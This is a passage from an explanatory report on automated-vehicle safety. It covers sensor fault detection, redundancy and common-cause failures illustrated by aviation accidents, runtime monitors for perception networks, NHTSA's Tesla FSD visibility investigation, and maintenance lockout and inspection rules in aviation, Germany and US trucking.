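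Once running, each sensor sends messages at a fixed rate, so the computer can detect a failure when they stop arriving. If a lidar sends ten messages a second and the computer declares a failure after three are missing, a car at 65 mph travels about 9 m before the computer detects the loss. Messages usually carry a counter and a checksum (a number calculated from the contents), so the computer can also detect repeated or corrupted ones.

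A heartbeat shows that a device is sending data, but the data may still be wrong. A camera with a frozen image may keep sending the same picture 30 times a second, with a new counter value on each copy. Software can catch this by checking for identical frames, because even a camera pointed at a blank wall produces slightly different noise in every frame.

A working sensor can also point the wrong way. The car combines data from its sensors using stored figures for each one's position and direction. If a knock turns a camera by 1 degree, an object 50 m away appears almost 0.9 m to one side, about a quarter of a lane. Workshops correct the error with targets at known positions. On the road, software can project lidar points onto the camera image and check whether the edges of objects line up. This check works better on a street of parked cars than on an empty highway, and it doesn't show which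 sensor has moved.

Software has to detect dirt on a sensor by its effects, because dirt causes no electrical fault. As a car drives, the scene moves across a camera's image while a smear on the lens stays in place. Lidar gives a more direct sign, because dirt on its window reflects part of each pulse straight back and produces strong echoes at almost zero range. A radar covered in wet snow may report few objects, which looks like an empty road until the car passes something the radar should have detected.

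A smear on a sensor is harder to detect while the car is parked, because little in the view moves. The pre-departure check may therefore have to rely on the result from the last trip, which overnight frost can invalidate. A cautious operator would clean the sensors or have someone inspect them before departure.

The operator also has to decide how much dirt to allow, and a percentage of the field of view is a poor measure. A pedestrian half a meter wide fills about 1 degree of a lidar's view at 30 m. A patch of dirt that blocks 1 degree removes less than 0.3% of a full circle, but it can hide that pedestrian if it is straight ahead. The limit should be strictest in the directions where the car most needs to detect something.

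### Two sensors or three

Comparing sensors catches errors that a sensor can't detect on its own. If two sensors measure the same quantity, a computer can detect that they disagree but can't determine which one is wrong. With three, it can reject the one that differs from the other two, or use the middle value, which stays reasonable if one sensor fails.

Let *p* be the chance that a sensor fails during a trip. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two of three sensors fail is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

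Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high, but it used only one of the vanes on each flight. On October 29, 2018, the left vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. On March 10, 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff while the right one read about 15, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

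Comparing the two vanes' readings would have revealed the fault on both flights. Boeing had intended the cockpit display to alert pilots to a disagreement, but a software error left the alert inactive on aircraft without an optional indicator. The redesigned MCAS compares the readings and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It still cannot determine which vane is right, but it doesn't have to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

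Two sensors are therefore enough when the vehicle can do without the function they support. They are enough before a trip, because the vehicle should not leave if they disagree. A driverless car on a highway can't switch off obstacle detection, so it needs enough working sensors to reach a safe place and stop.

### Counting satellites

The same reasoning applies to satellite navigation, with larger numbers. A receiver calculates four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and its clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation, so four satellites always produce a position that fits all four signals perfectly, even if one is wrong.

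A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect faults. If no single position fits all five signals, at least one of them is faulty. But the receiver can't tell which, because any four signals will fit some position. With a sixth satellite, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and test whether the remaining five are consistent. If one satellite is faulty, only the group without it should pass, so the receiver can exclude that satellite. Aviation calls this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM.

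The satellites must also be well spread across the sky, or a large position error may produce only a small inconsistency. The receiver therefore calculates how large an undetected error could be and compares this with a limit for the phase of flight, such as 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) on a basic approach.

An operator can work out before takeoff whether RAIM will be available along the route, because satellite orbits are predictable. For flights that depend on some older GPS receivers, US guidance advises operators to delay, cancel or reroute if the prediction shows a gap of more than five minutes.

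RAIM works less well on city streets. Tall buildings block some satellites and reflect the signals of others, so several signals can be wrong at once, while the basic method assumes a single fault. A limit of 556 m would also be useless to a car, which must know its position to well within a meter to stay in its lane. Many driverless cars therefore locate themselves mainly by matching their surroundings against a stored map and use satellite navigation only as a supplement.

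### When the majority is wrong

Voting works well only when sensors fail independently. In November 2008, workers in Perpignan, France, rinsed an Airbus A320 with water without protecting its three angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of them. On November 27, during XL Airways Germany flight 888T, a test flight at the end of the aircraft's lease, the water froze and the two sensors stuck at almost the same angle. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was working correctly, because its reading differed from the other two.

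The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate its automatic protection against stalling. The protection relied on the frozen vanes and did not activate. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. French investigators attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control during an improvised demonstration, so the sensors were only part of the cause. But the crew would have had no reason to attempt the demonstration if they had known the vanes were frozen.

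Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several devices at once. Suppose that in the earlier calculation, 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The chance of losing the majority rises from 3 in a million to about 53 in a million, and the shared cause accounts for 50 of those. Adding more sensors of the same kind would barely reduce the risk.

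Comparing the vanes' angle with the aircraft's speed could have caught the frozen vanes. An aircraft in level flight has to raise its nose as it slows, so a vane that stays at one angle while the speed drops is probably stuck. The problem recurred in November 2014, when two vanes froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. This time the protection activated when it shouldn't have, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

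Road vehicles reduce the risk of common-cause failure by combining sensors that work in different ways, but their readings are harder to compare than those of identical sensors. Suppose a car has stalled in thick fog, and the radar detects it but the cameras and lidar can't detect anything at that distance. Their failure to detect the car is almost no evidence that the road is clear, but software that took a simple majority vote would conclude that it is. The software should weight each sensor by what it can detect in the current conditions, so it first has to recognize the fog.

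Different sensors can also fail together if they share a power supply, a clock or a software update. An empty cleaning-fluid tank may likewise leave every camera dirty.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as outside the ODD

The neural network that interprets sensor data can make mistakes even when all the sensors are clean, aligned and in agreement. Monitoring its confidence scores will not reveal an object it misses, because a missed object has no score.

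In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose adjusting confidence in a detector according to measured conditions. For a valet-parking system, they work backward from a collision with a pedestrian to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, poor light and speed. A Bayesian network, which represents how probabilities depend on one another, combines readings of these conditions with uncertainty about the detector and its training data. The network estimates the probability that the detector is working correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

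They also use simulations to refine the ODD's limits. Someone should review such output, because two of the rules they publish conflict. For a car at 60 km/h in dry weather, with the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts the car inside its ODD and the other puts it outside.

Another approach is to detect inputs unlike those in the network's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. This differs from an ODD check, which compares conditions with limits that engineers wrote. An input can be unlike the training data even when conditions are within the ODD, or similar to it when they are outside the ODD.

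*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes software trained to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of the initial 12,212 synthetic training images met the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, so the researchers discarded the rest. Had they kept them, new images from those positions would have resembled the training data even though the positions were outside the ODD. The rare traffic sign mentioned earlier is the opposite case, since it is within the ODD but unlike the training data.

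Neither test establishes that the network has made a mistake. It may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on a familiar one. The researchers therefore added a monitor that looks for signs of error inside the network, and compared three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft was within a cone leading to the runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with limits on its attitude as well.
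- The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, color saturation, variety of pixel values and quantity of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training set.
- The model-error monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, and rejected results with values outside that range.

The test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The network made an error on 20% of the images, either missing the runway or drawing a box that did not match it closely enough. The table shows the share of those errors that each monitor caught and the share of correct results that it rejected.

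| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors, but only the model-error monitor was clearly better than chance. Two others did little better than rejecting images at random, which would catch errors and reject correct results at the same rate.

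This comparison somewhat underrates the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject any image from outside the limits, even if the network found the runway. The monitor also couldn't enforce the written ODD's requirement for clear daylight with no fog or rain, because the images came with no weather data. It checked only position and attitude.

The researchers then degraded the test images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position was unchanged. The other two monitors gave very uneven results.

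| Test images | Network errors | Errors caught by unfamiliar-input monitor | Correct results it rejected | Errors caught by model-error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Thick fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Medium "frosted" blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

In thick fog, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected nearly everything, although the network was still right about 71% of the images. With heavy noise it rejected every image, which was sensible given how often the network failed. But it largely missed medium frosted blur, even though the network's error rate had nearly doubled. Presumably this blur barely changed the four measured properties. The miss matters because frosted blur is probably the closest of the tested effects to frost on a lens.

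The model-error monitor did worst under heavy noise, when the network was making the most errors. The researchers explain that the monitor relies on the network's internal values, so whatever disrupts the network can disrupt the monitor too. This is another common-cause failure. They suggest running the unfamiliar-input monitor first, then using the model-error monitor on the images that pass.

These monitors were simple, built for one small network and tested on synthetic images, so a commercial system could do much better. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

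### Reading the ODD from camera images

Data is often missing, as the weather data was in that experiment, because many ODD attributes have no sensor of their own. Cameras can capture many of these attributes, including faded lane markings, snow and temporary signs. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, could in principle recognize them without special training.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four such models on 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions. They first tried different instructions on one model, GPT-4o. Given a plain list of the conditions, it identified the right one in 40% of the photographs. The figure rose to 73% when the researchers split the task into five prompts, each giving the model a specialist role, such as weather expert, and reasoning steps to follow.

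Asking the model to reconsider its first answers reduced the figure from 40% to 36%. A second check by the same model is not independent of the first, as was also true of the second fuel check on flight 143.

With the best prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 73% of the conditions, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo 45%. For weather alone, Maverick did best, with 77%. The researchers had chosen mostly daytime pictures that showed each condition unambiguously, so the models would probably do worse on harder cases such as drizzle at dusk.

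This test can't show how often the models would raise false alarms, because each photograph was labeled only with its main condition and the researchers could not tell whether a model was wrong to name others. They measured false alarms on a separate collection of street images with fewer and simpler categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the labeled objects in those images, and 18% of its reports were wrong. Gemini found 98%, but 29% of its reports were wrong. A false alarm could make a car stop unnecessarily, which the researchers note is itself a hazard in dense traffic.

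Ünal and colleagues judge 73% too low for a sensor on board a vehicle, because a missed condition could let the system start when it shouldn't. They see more promise in offline work such as auditing a route beforehand. That would suit a pre-departure check, since a person could review the results and a fast answer isn't needed. The best prompts used over 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions per photograph. The models in the study are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. Before relying on one, a developer would still need to know its rates of misses and false alarms in the conditions that the ODD excludes.

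### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the conditions it looks for are rare. Let *b* be the share of checks in which conditions are really outside the limits, *c* the share of those cases that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of acceptable cases in which it raises a false alarm. Then

share of alarms that are true = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

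Suppose conditions are outside the limits in 1% of checks. The monitor detects 95% of these cases, and it raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks made when conditions are within the limits. In 10,000 checks, conditions are outside the limits 100 times, and the monitor detects 95 of these cases. In the other 9,900 checks, it raises 198 false alarms. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32%, are correct.

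In another climate, a different share of the same monitor's alarms would be true. If conditions were outside the limits 10% of the time, 84% of its alarms would be true. If they were outside only 0.1% of the time, fewer than 5% would be. An operator who moves a fleet from a stormy city to a dry one should therefore expect a larger share of alarms to be false, even if the monitor works as well as before.

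A car may still need to act on an alarm that is probably false. In the earlier decision-rule example, the car should refuse to operate whenever the risk of harm exceeds one in a thousand. If one in a hundred trips outside the limits ends in harm, an alarm that is 32% likely to be true implies a risk of about three in a thousand. That is three times the threshold, so the car should still refuse.

Combining two monitors can reduce false alarms or missed cases, but usually not both. The figures below assume that the two monitors have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

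| Rule | Cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | True share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Alarm if either monitor responds | 99.8 | 392 | 20% |
| Alarm only if both respond | 90 | 4 | 96% |

Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms and misses only five more cases, provided the monitors make mistakes independently. Two monitors that use the same camera will often make the same mistakes, which makes the gain much smaller.

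A false alarm rate also means little without a period of time. A rate of 2% per trip might be tolerable, but a monitor that checked once a second with a 2% rate per check would produce about 70 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require an alarm to persist before the car acts on it, but if they choose three seconds, a car at 65 mph travels 87 m before it responds.

A driver who finds that two out of three warnings are false may start ignoring them, and a manufacturer may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold or make the warnings less intrusive. Either change would make the car more pleasant to use, but also more likely to enter dangerous conditions without an effective warning.

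### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible for deciding whether conditions suit it. The system detects the road ahead with cameras alone. A driver may see well through the windshield while low sun blinds a camera, so the driver depends on the car for a warning.

When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system" to recognize when the cameras could not see well enough. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a person. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) presents the findings from the first phase of the investigation.

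In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A last-moment alert does little good. At 65 mph, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react travels 73 m before braking and another 61 m while stopping on dry pavement, so the alert has to come at least 134 m before the obstacle, and earlier on a wet road.

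Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but apparently not the other six. In April 2025, Tesla announced that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates glare. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars.

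The nine crashes on NHTSA's list show that the detection system can fail, but not how often it does, because the list would not include drivers who heeded a timely warning and avoided a crash. The list may also be missing some crashes, since Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA asked for more useful figures in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026). It wants the numbers of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct non-alarms for two versions of the detection system, and the thresholds that trigger an alarm. With these, NHTSA could do the alarm calculations for the real system. It also asks how many training images showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and how much time passes from the first sight of an obscured area to its detection, and from detection to the alert.

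NHTSA also asks Tesla for details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any increase in missed cases. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Frequent false alarms are one possible explanation, but NHTSA's letter doesn't include Tesla's reasons.

In its letter, NHTSA distinguishes conditions that a car can compensate for from those it can't. Wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light. The investigation covers conditions that a car can't compensate for, such as fog, dust and severe glare. NHTSA also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.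 Radar would help most in fog and dust, which hardly affect it.

Drivers may also have been given the wrong idea about the system's limits. The letter quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches the system's design and its performance in tests. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

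Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. The public may not see all of them, because Tesla had sought to keep parts of its earlier answers secret (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was still open in October 2026 (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). It has reached engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

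## Maintenance limits and lockouts

A maintenance lockout keeps the automated driving system from engaging until someone has dealt with a problem, such as a dead radar. Without the lockout, the car could still set off after a self-test had detected the failure. Engineers can also apply lockouts to problems that no self-test reports, such as an overdue inspection.

A simple lockout might require four conditions before every trip:

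1. The last inspection is within the permitted interval.
2. No fault that rules out driving is still open.
3. Each sensor's last calibration is more recent than its installation.
4. The software and maps are no older than a set version.

Suppose a workshop replaces a car's front camera and forgets to calibrate it. The new camera passes its self-test, but the car stays parked because it meets every condition except the third. It should stay parked, since a working camera that points slightly the wrong way gives the wrong position for everything it detects.

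These conditions rely on records, which can be incomplete. If the computer identifies a new camera by its serial number, it won't detect that a body shop removed and refitted the existing camera while repairing a bumper. The computer also has to treat a missing record as a failed condition, or anyone could unlock the car by deleting the record.

### From fault to release

| Step | What should happen | How it can go wrong |
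|---|---|---|
| Fault record | The car or a person logs the fault | Someone leaves it out, or a reset erases it |
| Block | The system refuses to engage | Someone classes the fault as minor |
| Repair | A technician fixes the cause | The technician fixes something else, or the new part is bad |
| Verified release | A test confirms the repair and an authorized person signs | The person signs without a test |
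| Log | The operator keeps the history | Nobody connects a repeat fault with the earlier one |

Several of these failures preceded the crash of Lion Air flight 610, whose left angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the vane, a replacement that technicians in Bali installed the day before the crash. The maintenance manual required a test after installation, which should have exposed an error of that size. The technician had not recorded the test readings, and the investigators did not accept the photographs offered as proof of the test.

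On the next flight, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column and the aircraft repeatedly trimmed its nose down. The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stall warning. Technicians in Jakarta cleaned and tested other parts, then released the aircraft, which crashed the following morning. A computer that took the test readings itself and blocked the flight without them would have been harder to bypass than a required signature.

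A strict lockout also gives staff a reason not to report faults, because a recorded fault grounds the vehicle. Automatic logging removes some of their discretion over reporting, but it doesn't solve intermittent faults, such as a loose connector that fails on rough roads and works in the workshop. A technician who can't reproduce the fault may close it as "no fault found". One remedy is to count repeats, so that the third report of the same fault blocks the vehicle until someone replaces the part. Informal workarounds are another risk, as with the circuit breaker on Air Canada flight 143.

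### Aviation's minimum equipment list

Under the US rule 14 CFR 91.213 (eCFR, *Inoperative instruments and equipment*), nobody may take off with broken instruments or equipment unless an approved minimum equipment list allows it, apart from some exceptions for simpler aircraft. Without these allowances, airlines would cancel many safe flights. The list can't include anything essential for safety in all operating conditions, or anything that a safety directive or the rules for that kind of flight require.

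FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how airlines write and use these lists. A board of FAA specialists prepares a master list for each type of aircraft, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then derives its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and submits it for approval. Any equipment related to airworthiness that isn't on the list must work. An ODD written as a list of allowed conditions likewise rules out anything not listed.

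Each entry has a repair category that sets a deadline. The day of discovery doesn't count.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Deadline for a fault recorded on January 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set in the entry itself | Depends on the entry |
| B | 3 days | End of January 29 |
| C | 10 days | End of February 5 |
| D | 120 days | End of May 26 |

An airline may extend a category B or C repair deadline once on its own authority, by no more than the original interval, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours. A category C fault can therefore stay open for up to 20 days. Further extensions, and any extension for categories A and D, need the FAA's agreement.

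Deadlines matter because the longer a fault stays open, the more likely a second failure becomes. If the backup for a broken part fails on average once in 1,000 days of use, the chance of losing it too is about 0.3% over 3 days, 1% over 10 days and 11% over 120 days. Anyone who proposes a new entry for the master list must describe the next most critical failure. The airline must also track the number of open faults on each aircraft, since two faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

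Deferring a repair can take work. A mechanic might have to lock a valve closed before the flight, or a dispatcher might have to plan a different route. If a fault appears while the aircraft is taxiing, somebody must repair it or formally defer the repair before takeoff.

Owners of simpler aircraft, such as small piston airplanes, can sometimes fly with broken equipment without an approved list. The equipment must not be required for the flight, someone must remove it or deactivate and label it, and a pilot or mechanic must decide that it poses no hazard. The FAA's *Cochran 2015 Legal Interpretation* (2015) counts disabled equipment as inoperative, so an owner can't avoid the rule by switching the item off. The owner must also deal with the item at the next required inspection, under a separate rule cited in another FAA letter. A comparable rule for cars would prevent an operator from clearing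 a sensor fault by deleting the sensor from a configuration file.

After a repair, an authorized person has to approve the aircraft for return to service. This can be a licensed mechanic, a certified repair station or the airline itself, depending on the work. The record describes the work and includes the date, a signature and a certificate number. The signature covers only the work described. For an airline's most critical repairs, the person who did the work may not also do the required inspection. If nobody can repair the aircraft where it is, the FAA can issue a special permit to fly it to a workshop.

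### A car with one sensor missing

Distance measuring equipment is a radio device that tells pilots how far they are from a beacon on the ground. The sample list entry in the FAA's guide reads: "May be inoperative provided flight remains below FL 240" (24,000 feet). A broken unit therefore limits the aircraft's altitude but doesn't ground it. Jets burn more fuel at lower altitudes, so the dispatcher has to replan the flight. An aircraft without a working landing light may be restricted to daytime flights, and one without working de-icing equipment to flights that avoid icing conditions.

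A car that has lost one sensor could follow the same principle. Suppose its long-range lidar has failed, and it can reliably detect obstacles at 50 m without the lidar, compared with 100 m before. The stopping-distance formula then lowers its top speed on a wet road from 58 mph to 40 mph. The car can still serve downtown streets in the rain but should refuse a trip that needs a highway. An operator's list might include these entries (the figures are illustrative):

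| Out of order | May the car take trips? | Conditions | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin display | Yes | Audio messages work | 10 days |
| Long-range lidar | Yes | 40 mph at most, no fog or ice, all front cameras and radar working | 3 days |
| Front camera not calibrated | No | Tow, or human driver to the workshop | Before the next trip |
| One of two braking circuits | No | Tow only | Before the next trip |

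Aviation's model doesn't transfer perfectly to driverless cars. The FAA asks what will take over the function of a broken item, and in an aircraft the answer is often a pilot. In a driverless car, it has to be another sensor or a narrower ODD. A neural network trained on combined camera and lidar data could also become less accurate without lidar, even on objects that the cameras capture clearly, so engineers have to test the car with the lidar removed. A car with 20 sensors can lose one in 20 ways and two in 190 ways. A developer would probably test the single losses and a few of the pairs, and prevent the car from starting with any other combination of failures.

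Outsiders can't tell which faults a robotaxi may carry passengers with, or for how long, because no robotaxi company seems to publish a list of them.

### Germany's daily check

Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022), has the most detailed maintenance rules for road vehicles. Every day before service, the vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet operator, must carry out an extended departure check. It begins with a test drive to activate the systems. Staff then check the brakes, steering, lights, tires and wheels, chassis, safety-related electronics and sensors, and mechanical safety systems. The keeper must also fully inspect the vehicle every 90 days, following the manufacturer's maintenance information, and arrange an official roadworthiness test every six months.

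The people responsible need a master mechanic's qualification or a technical equivalent, as well as training from the vehicle's manufacturer. They must sign a report on each full inspection. The keeper stores the reports for six months and must then delete them, so only about two are on file at a time. An investigator looking for a fault that recurred every winter would need records from elsewhere.

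The ordinance's closest equivalent to a lockout applies after a breakdown. If a defect has caused the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition, the technical supervisor must take over the driving manually until the defect is permanently repaired. The supervisor is a qualified person who oversees the vehicle remotely. But the ordinance assigns these duties to people, and its maintenance provisions don't require the software to refuse to drive when a daily check is missing. As the main sanction, the authority must withdraw approval for the operating area if the keeper no longer meets the staffing and equipment requirements.

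In February 2026 Bitkom, the German technology industry association, objected to two of these duties. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate and the test drive unnecessary, because modern vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. The ordinance still contained both after an amendment in May.

If the daily check takes 20 minutes per car, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs 333 hours of skilled work a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The test drive is useful because some faults, such as a smear on a lens, are hard to detect until the car moves. An empty drive from the depot to the first passenger might reveal the same faults with less skilled work, provided that the car returned if it found one.

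Whether the 90-day inspection is excessive depends on how many faults self-diagnosis misses. Suppose each car develops a safety-related fault once in 1,000 days on average, and only the full inspection reveals it. The fault then goes undetected for an average of 45 days, so about 45 cars in a fleet of 1,000 have one at any time. If self-diagnosis catches 90% of faults immediately, the number falls to four or five. Bitkom's argument is therefore reasonable for electronics, which can report most of their own failures, but weaker for parts that nothing monitors, such as a cracked tire sidewall, a chafed cable or a loosening sensor bracket.

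A human driver sometimes notices such wear as a vibration, a smell or a pull to one side. Software can detect some of it indirectly. For example, a car that needs more steering correction than the rest of the fleet on the same straight road may have a worn suspension joint. Until developers know how much wear this kind of monitoring misses, a fixed maintenance interval is safer. Inspection results could later justify a longer one.

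### Inspections for driverless trucks

US rules for human-driven trucks require the driver to be satisfied that the truck is in safe condition before driving it. Officers can also inspect the truck at the roadside, with the driver helping by, for instance, working the brakes and lights. In the annual inspection campaign of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of enforcement officials and industry members, inspectors typically order off the road about a fifth of the vehicles they fully examine. A driverless truck has no driver to check it before a trip or help an officer inspect it.

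In September 2022, CVSA approved an alternative to the existing inspection system. Trucking company staff who have taken a 40-hour course and an exam must inspect each truck before dispatch, and a truck that fails cannot leave until it is repaired. The program covers trucks at Levels 4 and 5, while those at Levels 1 to 3 stay in the existing system (CVSA, 2023).

The procedures in CVSA (2025) require the truck to leave with no defects. The company uploads the inspection to a central database before the truck enters a public road. The record includes the time and place, the inspectors' names, the odometer readings, the weight and every item on the checklist. The truck needs another inspection within 24 hours. A truck averaging 60 mph without stopping would cover 1,440 miles in that time, so long routes need certified inspectors along the way. There were 68 certified inspectors in June 2025.

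In return, the truck can pass weigh stations without stopping. It signals that its automated driving system is engaged, and the station retrieves its inspection record. If the record has expired, the truck loses this privilege. If the truck sends no signal, officers assume that a human is driving and apply the normal rules. These defaults are sensible, but they take effect at the station, possibly hundreds of miles into the trip. The procedures don't describe a way for the truck itself to block automated driving when the inspection has expired, although a company could easily add one by having the software check the database before the system engages.

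Because the company inspects its own trucks, it has an incentive to pass them. Enforcement officers can therefore inspect trucks at random at its terminals and compare the uploaded weight with readings from scales in the road.

The zero-defect rule is stricter than a minimum equipment list, since a faulty marker light would keep the truck off the road even in daylight. This causes some false refusals, but the rule is simple to check, and no one has to judge which combinations of defects are safe. For a new kind of vehicle with few inspectors, the simplicity is probably worth the delays, but the rule may become expensive as fleets grow.

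The program is still at an early stage. On September 21, 2026, the truck developer Kodiak AI and the weigh-station service PrePass began connecting inspection records to roadside systems in Texas and Louisiana, according to The Trucker's *PrePass, Kodiak AI collaborate to advance safe, scalable driverless trucking nationwide*. Kodiak was preparing to start driverless runs on public highways by the end of the year. CVSA is not a regulator, and according to its 2022 announcement, the program does not waive existing rules until the system for sending data to officers is complete. *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that federal rules for driverless trucks were still at the planning stage in September.

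### Broader duties in UL 4600 and British law

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, has a chapter on maintenance. The developer must identify the maintenance and inspections that the safety case depends on, and argue that they will happen and be effective. Unlike Germany's rules, the standard doesn't set intervals. If a safety case assumes clean lenses, for example, the developer has to explain who cleans them and what happens if nobody does. This approach can cover hazards that a fixed checklist omits, but how well it works depends on the quality of the argument and the reviewer.

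British law is less specific about maintenance. Section 12 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allows the government to license operators of vehicles that travel without a responsible person on board. It says that operators should have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, but does not mention maintenance. The Act's explanatory notes list maintenance as part of an operator's oversight, but the actual duty will depend on regulations made under the Act. If a car needs a responsible person on board, that person must ensure that it is roadworthy, even while the system is driving.

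### Owners who postpone service

A fleet operator has a depot and a maintenance schedule, and could lose its license for neglecting maintenance. A private owner may skip a service because it is expensive or the car seems fine, and many owners never bring their cars in even for free recall repairs. Owners can easily ignore a warning light, so a lockout is more useful in private cars than in fleets.

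At Level 3, a lockout is also fairly mild, because the owner can still drive the car manually. But it could increase risk if the system, even with its service a month late, drives better than the owner. The lockout should therefore depend on what is overdue. An uncalibrated camera justifies an immediate lockout, while a late cabin-filter change doesn't justify one at all. For cases in between, the manufacturer could copy category C and give the owner ten days' grace, perhaps with a lower top speed, before locking the system.

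Lockouts are harder to manage for a private car without a steering wheel, because they make the car unusable and the owner may live hours from a workshop that can calibrate its sensors. The owner needs plenty of warning and some way to get the car to a workshop, like the special permit for aircraft, unless the fault makes even that trip unsafe.

### The right-to-repair objection

Whoever controls the release of a lockout can also control who gets the repair work. If only the manufacturer's software can clear the lockout, an independent mechanic may repair the car correctly and still be unable to return it to service. The owner then has to pay the manufacturer's price, and if the manufacturer stops supporting the model, the lockout may become permanent.

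In 2022 an independent workshop in Poland serviced several trains made by the Polish company Newag and found that they would not start afterward. The workshop hired a group of security researchers, Dragon Sector, who reported in 2023 that the trains' software was written to disable them under certain conditions, including a long stay at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop and the replacement of certain parts. Newag denied writing such code and took legal action against the researchers. If their analysis is right, the location condition could disable a train regardless of how well it had been serviced. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker John Deere in January 2025, alleging that it had restricted full repair software to its own dealers.

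Manufacturers' concerns about safety, liability and security are good reasons to require a reliable test before a repaired vehicle is released, but they don't show that the manufacturer must perform it. Manufacturers argue that automated driving is a special case because a badly aligned sensor can kill people who had no say in who repaired the car, and the manufacturer may be held responsible. Calibration may also need software that would help an attacker if it became public.

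In aviation, the FAA licenses mechanics and repair stations, and US rules require manufacturers to supply maintenance instructions to aircraft owners. An independent shop can therefore release an aircraft if it has the right qualifications and equipment. Independent shops can make mistakes, as the Florida shop did with the Lion Air vane, but a manufacturer's own workshop can make the same mistake, so the error is an argument for a better test after installation.

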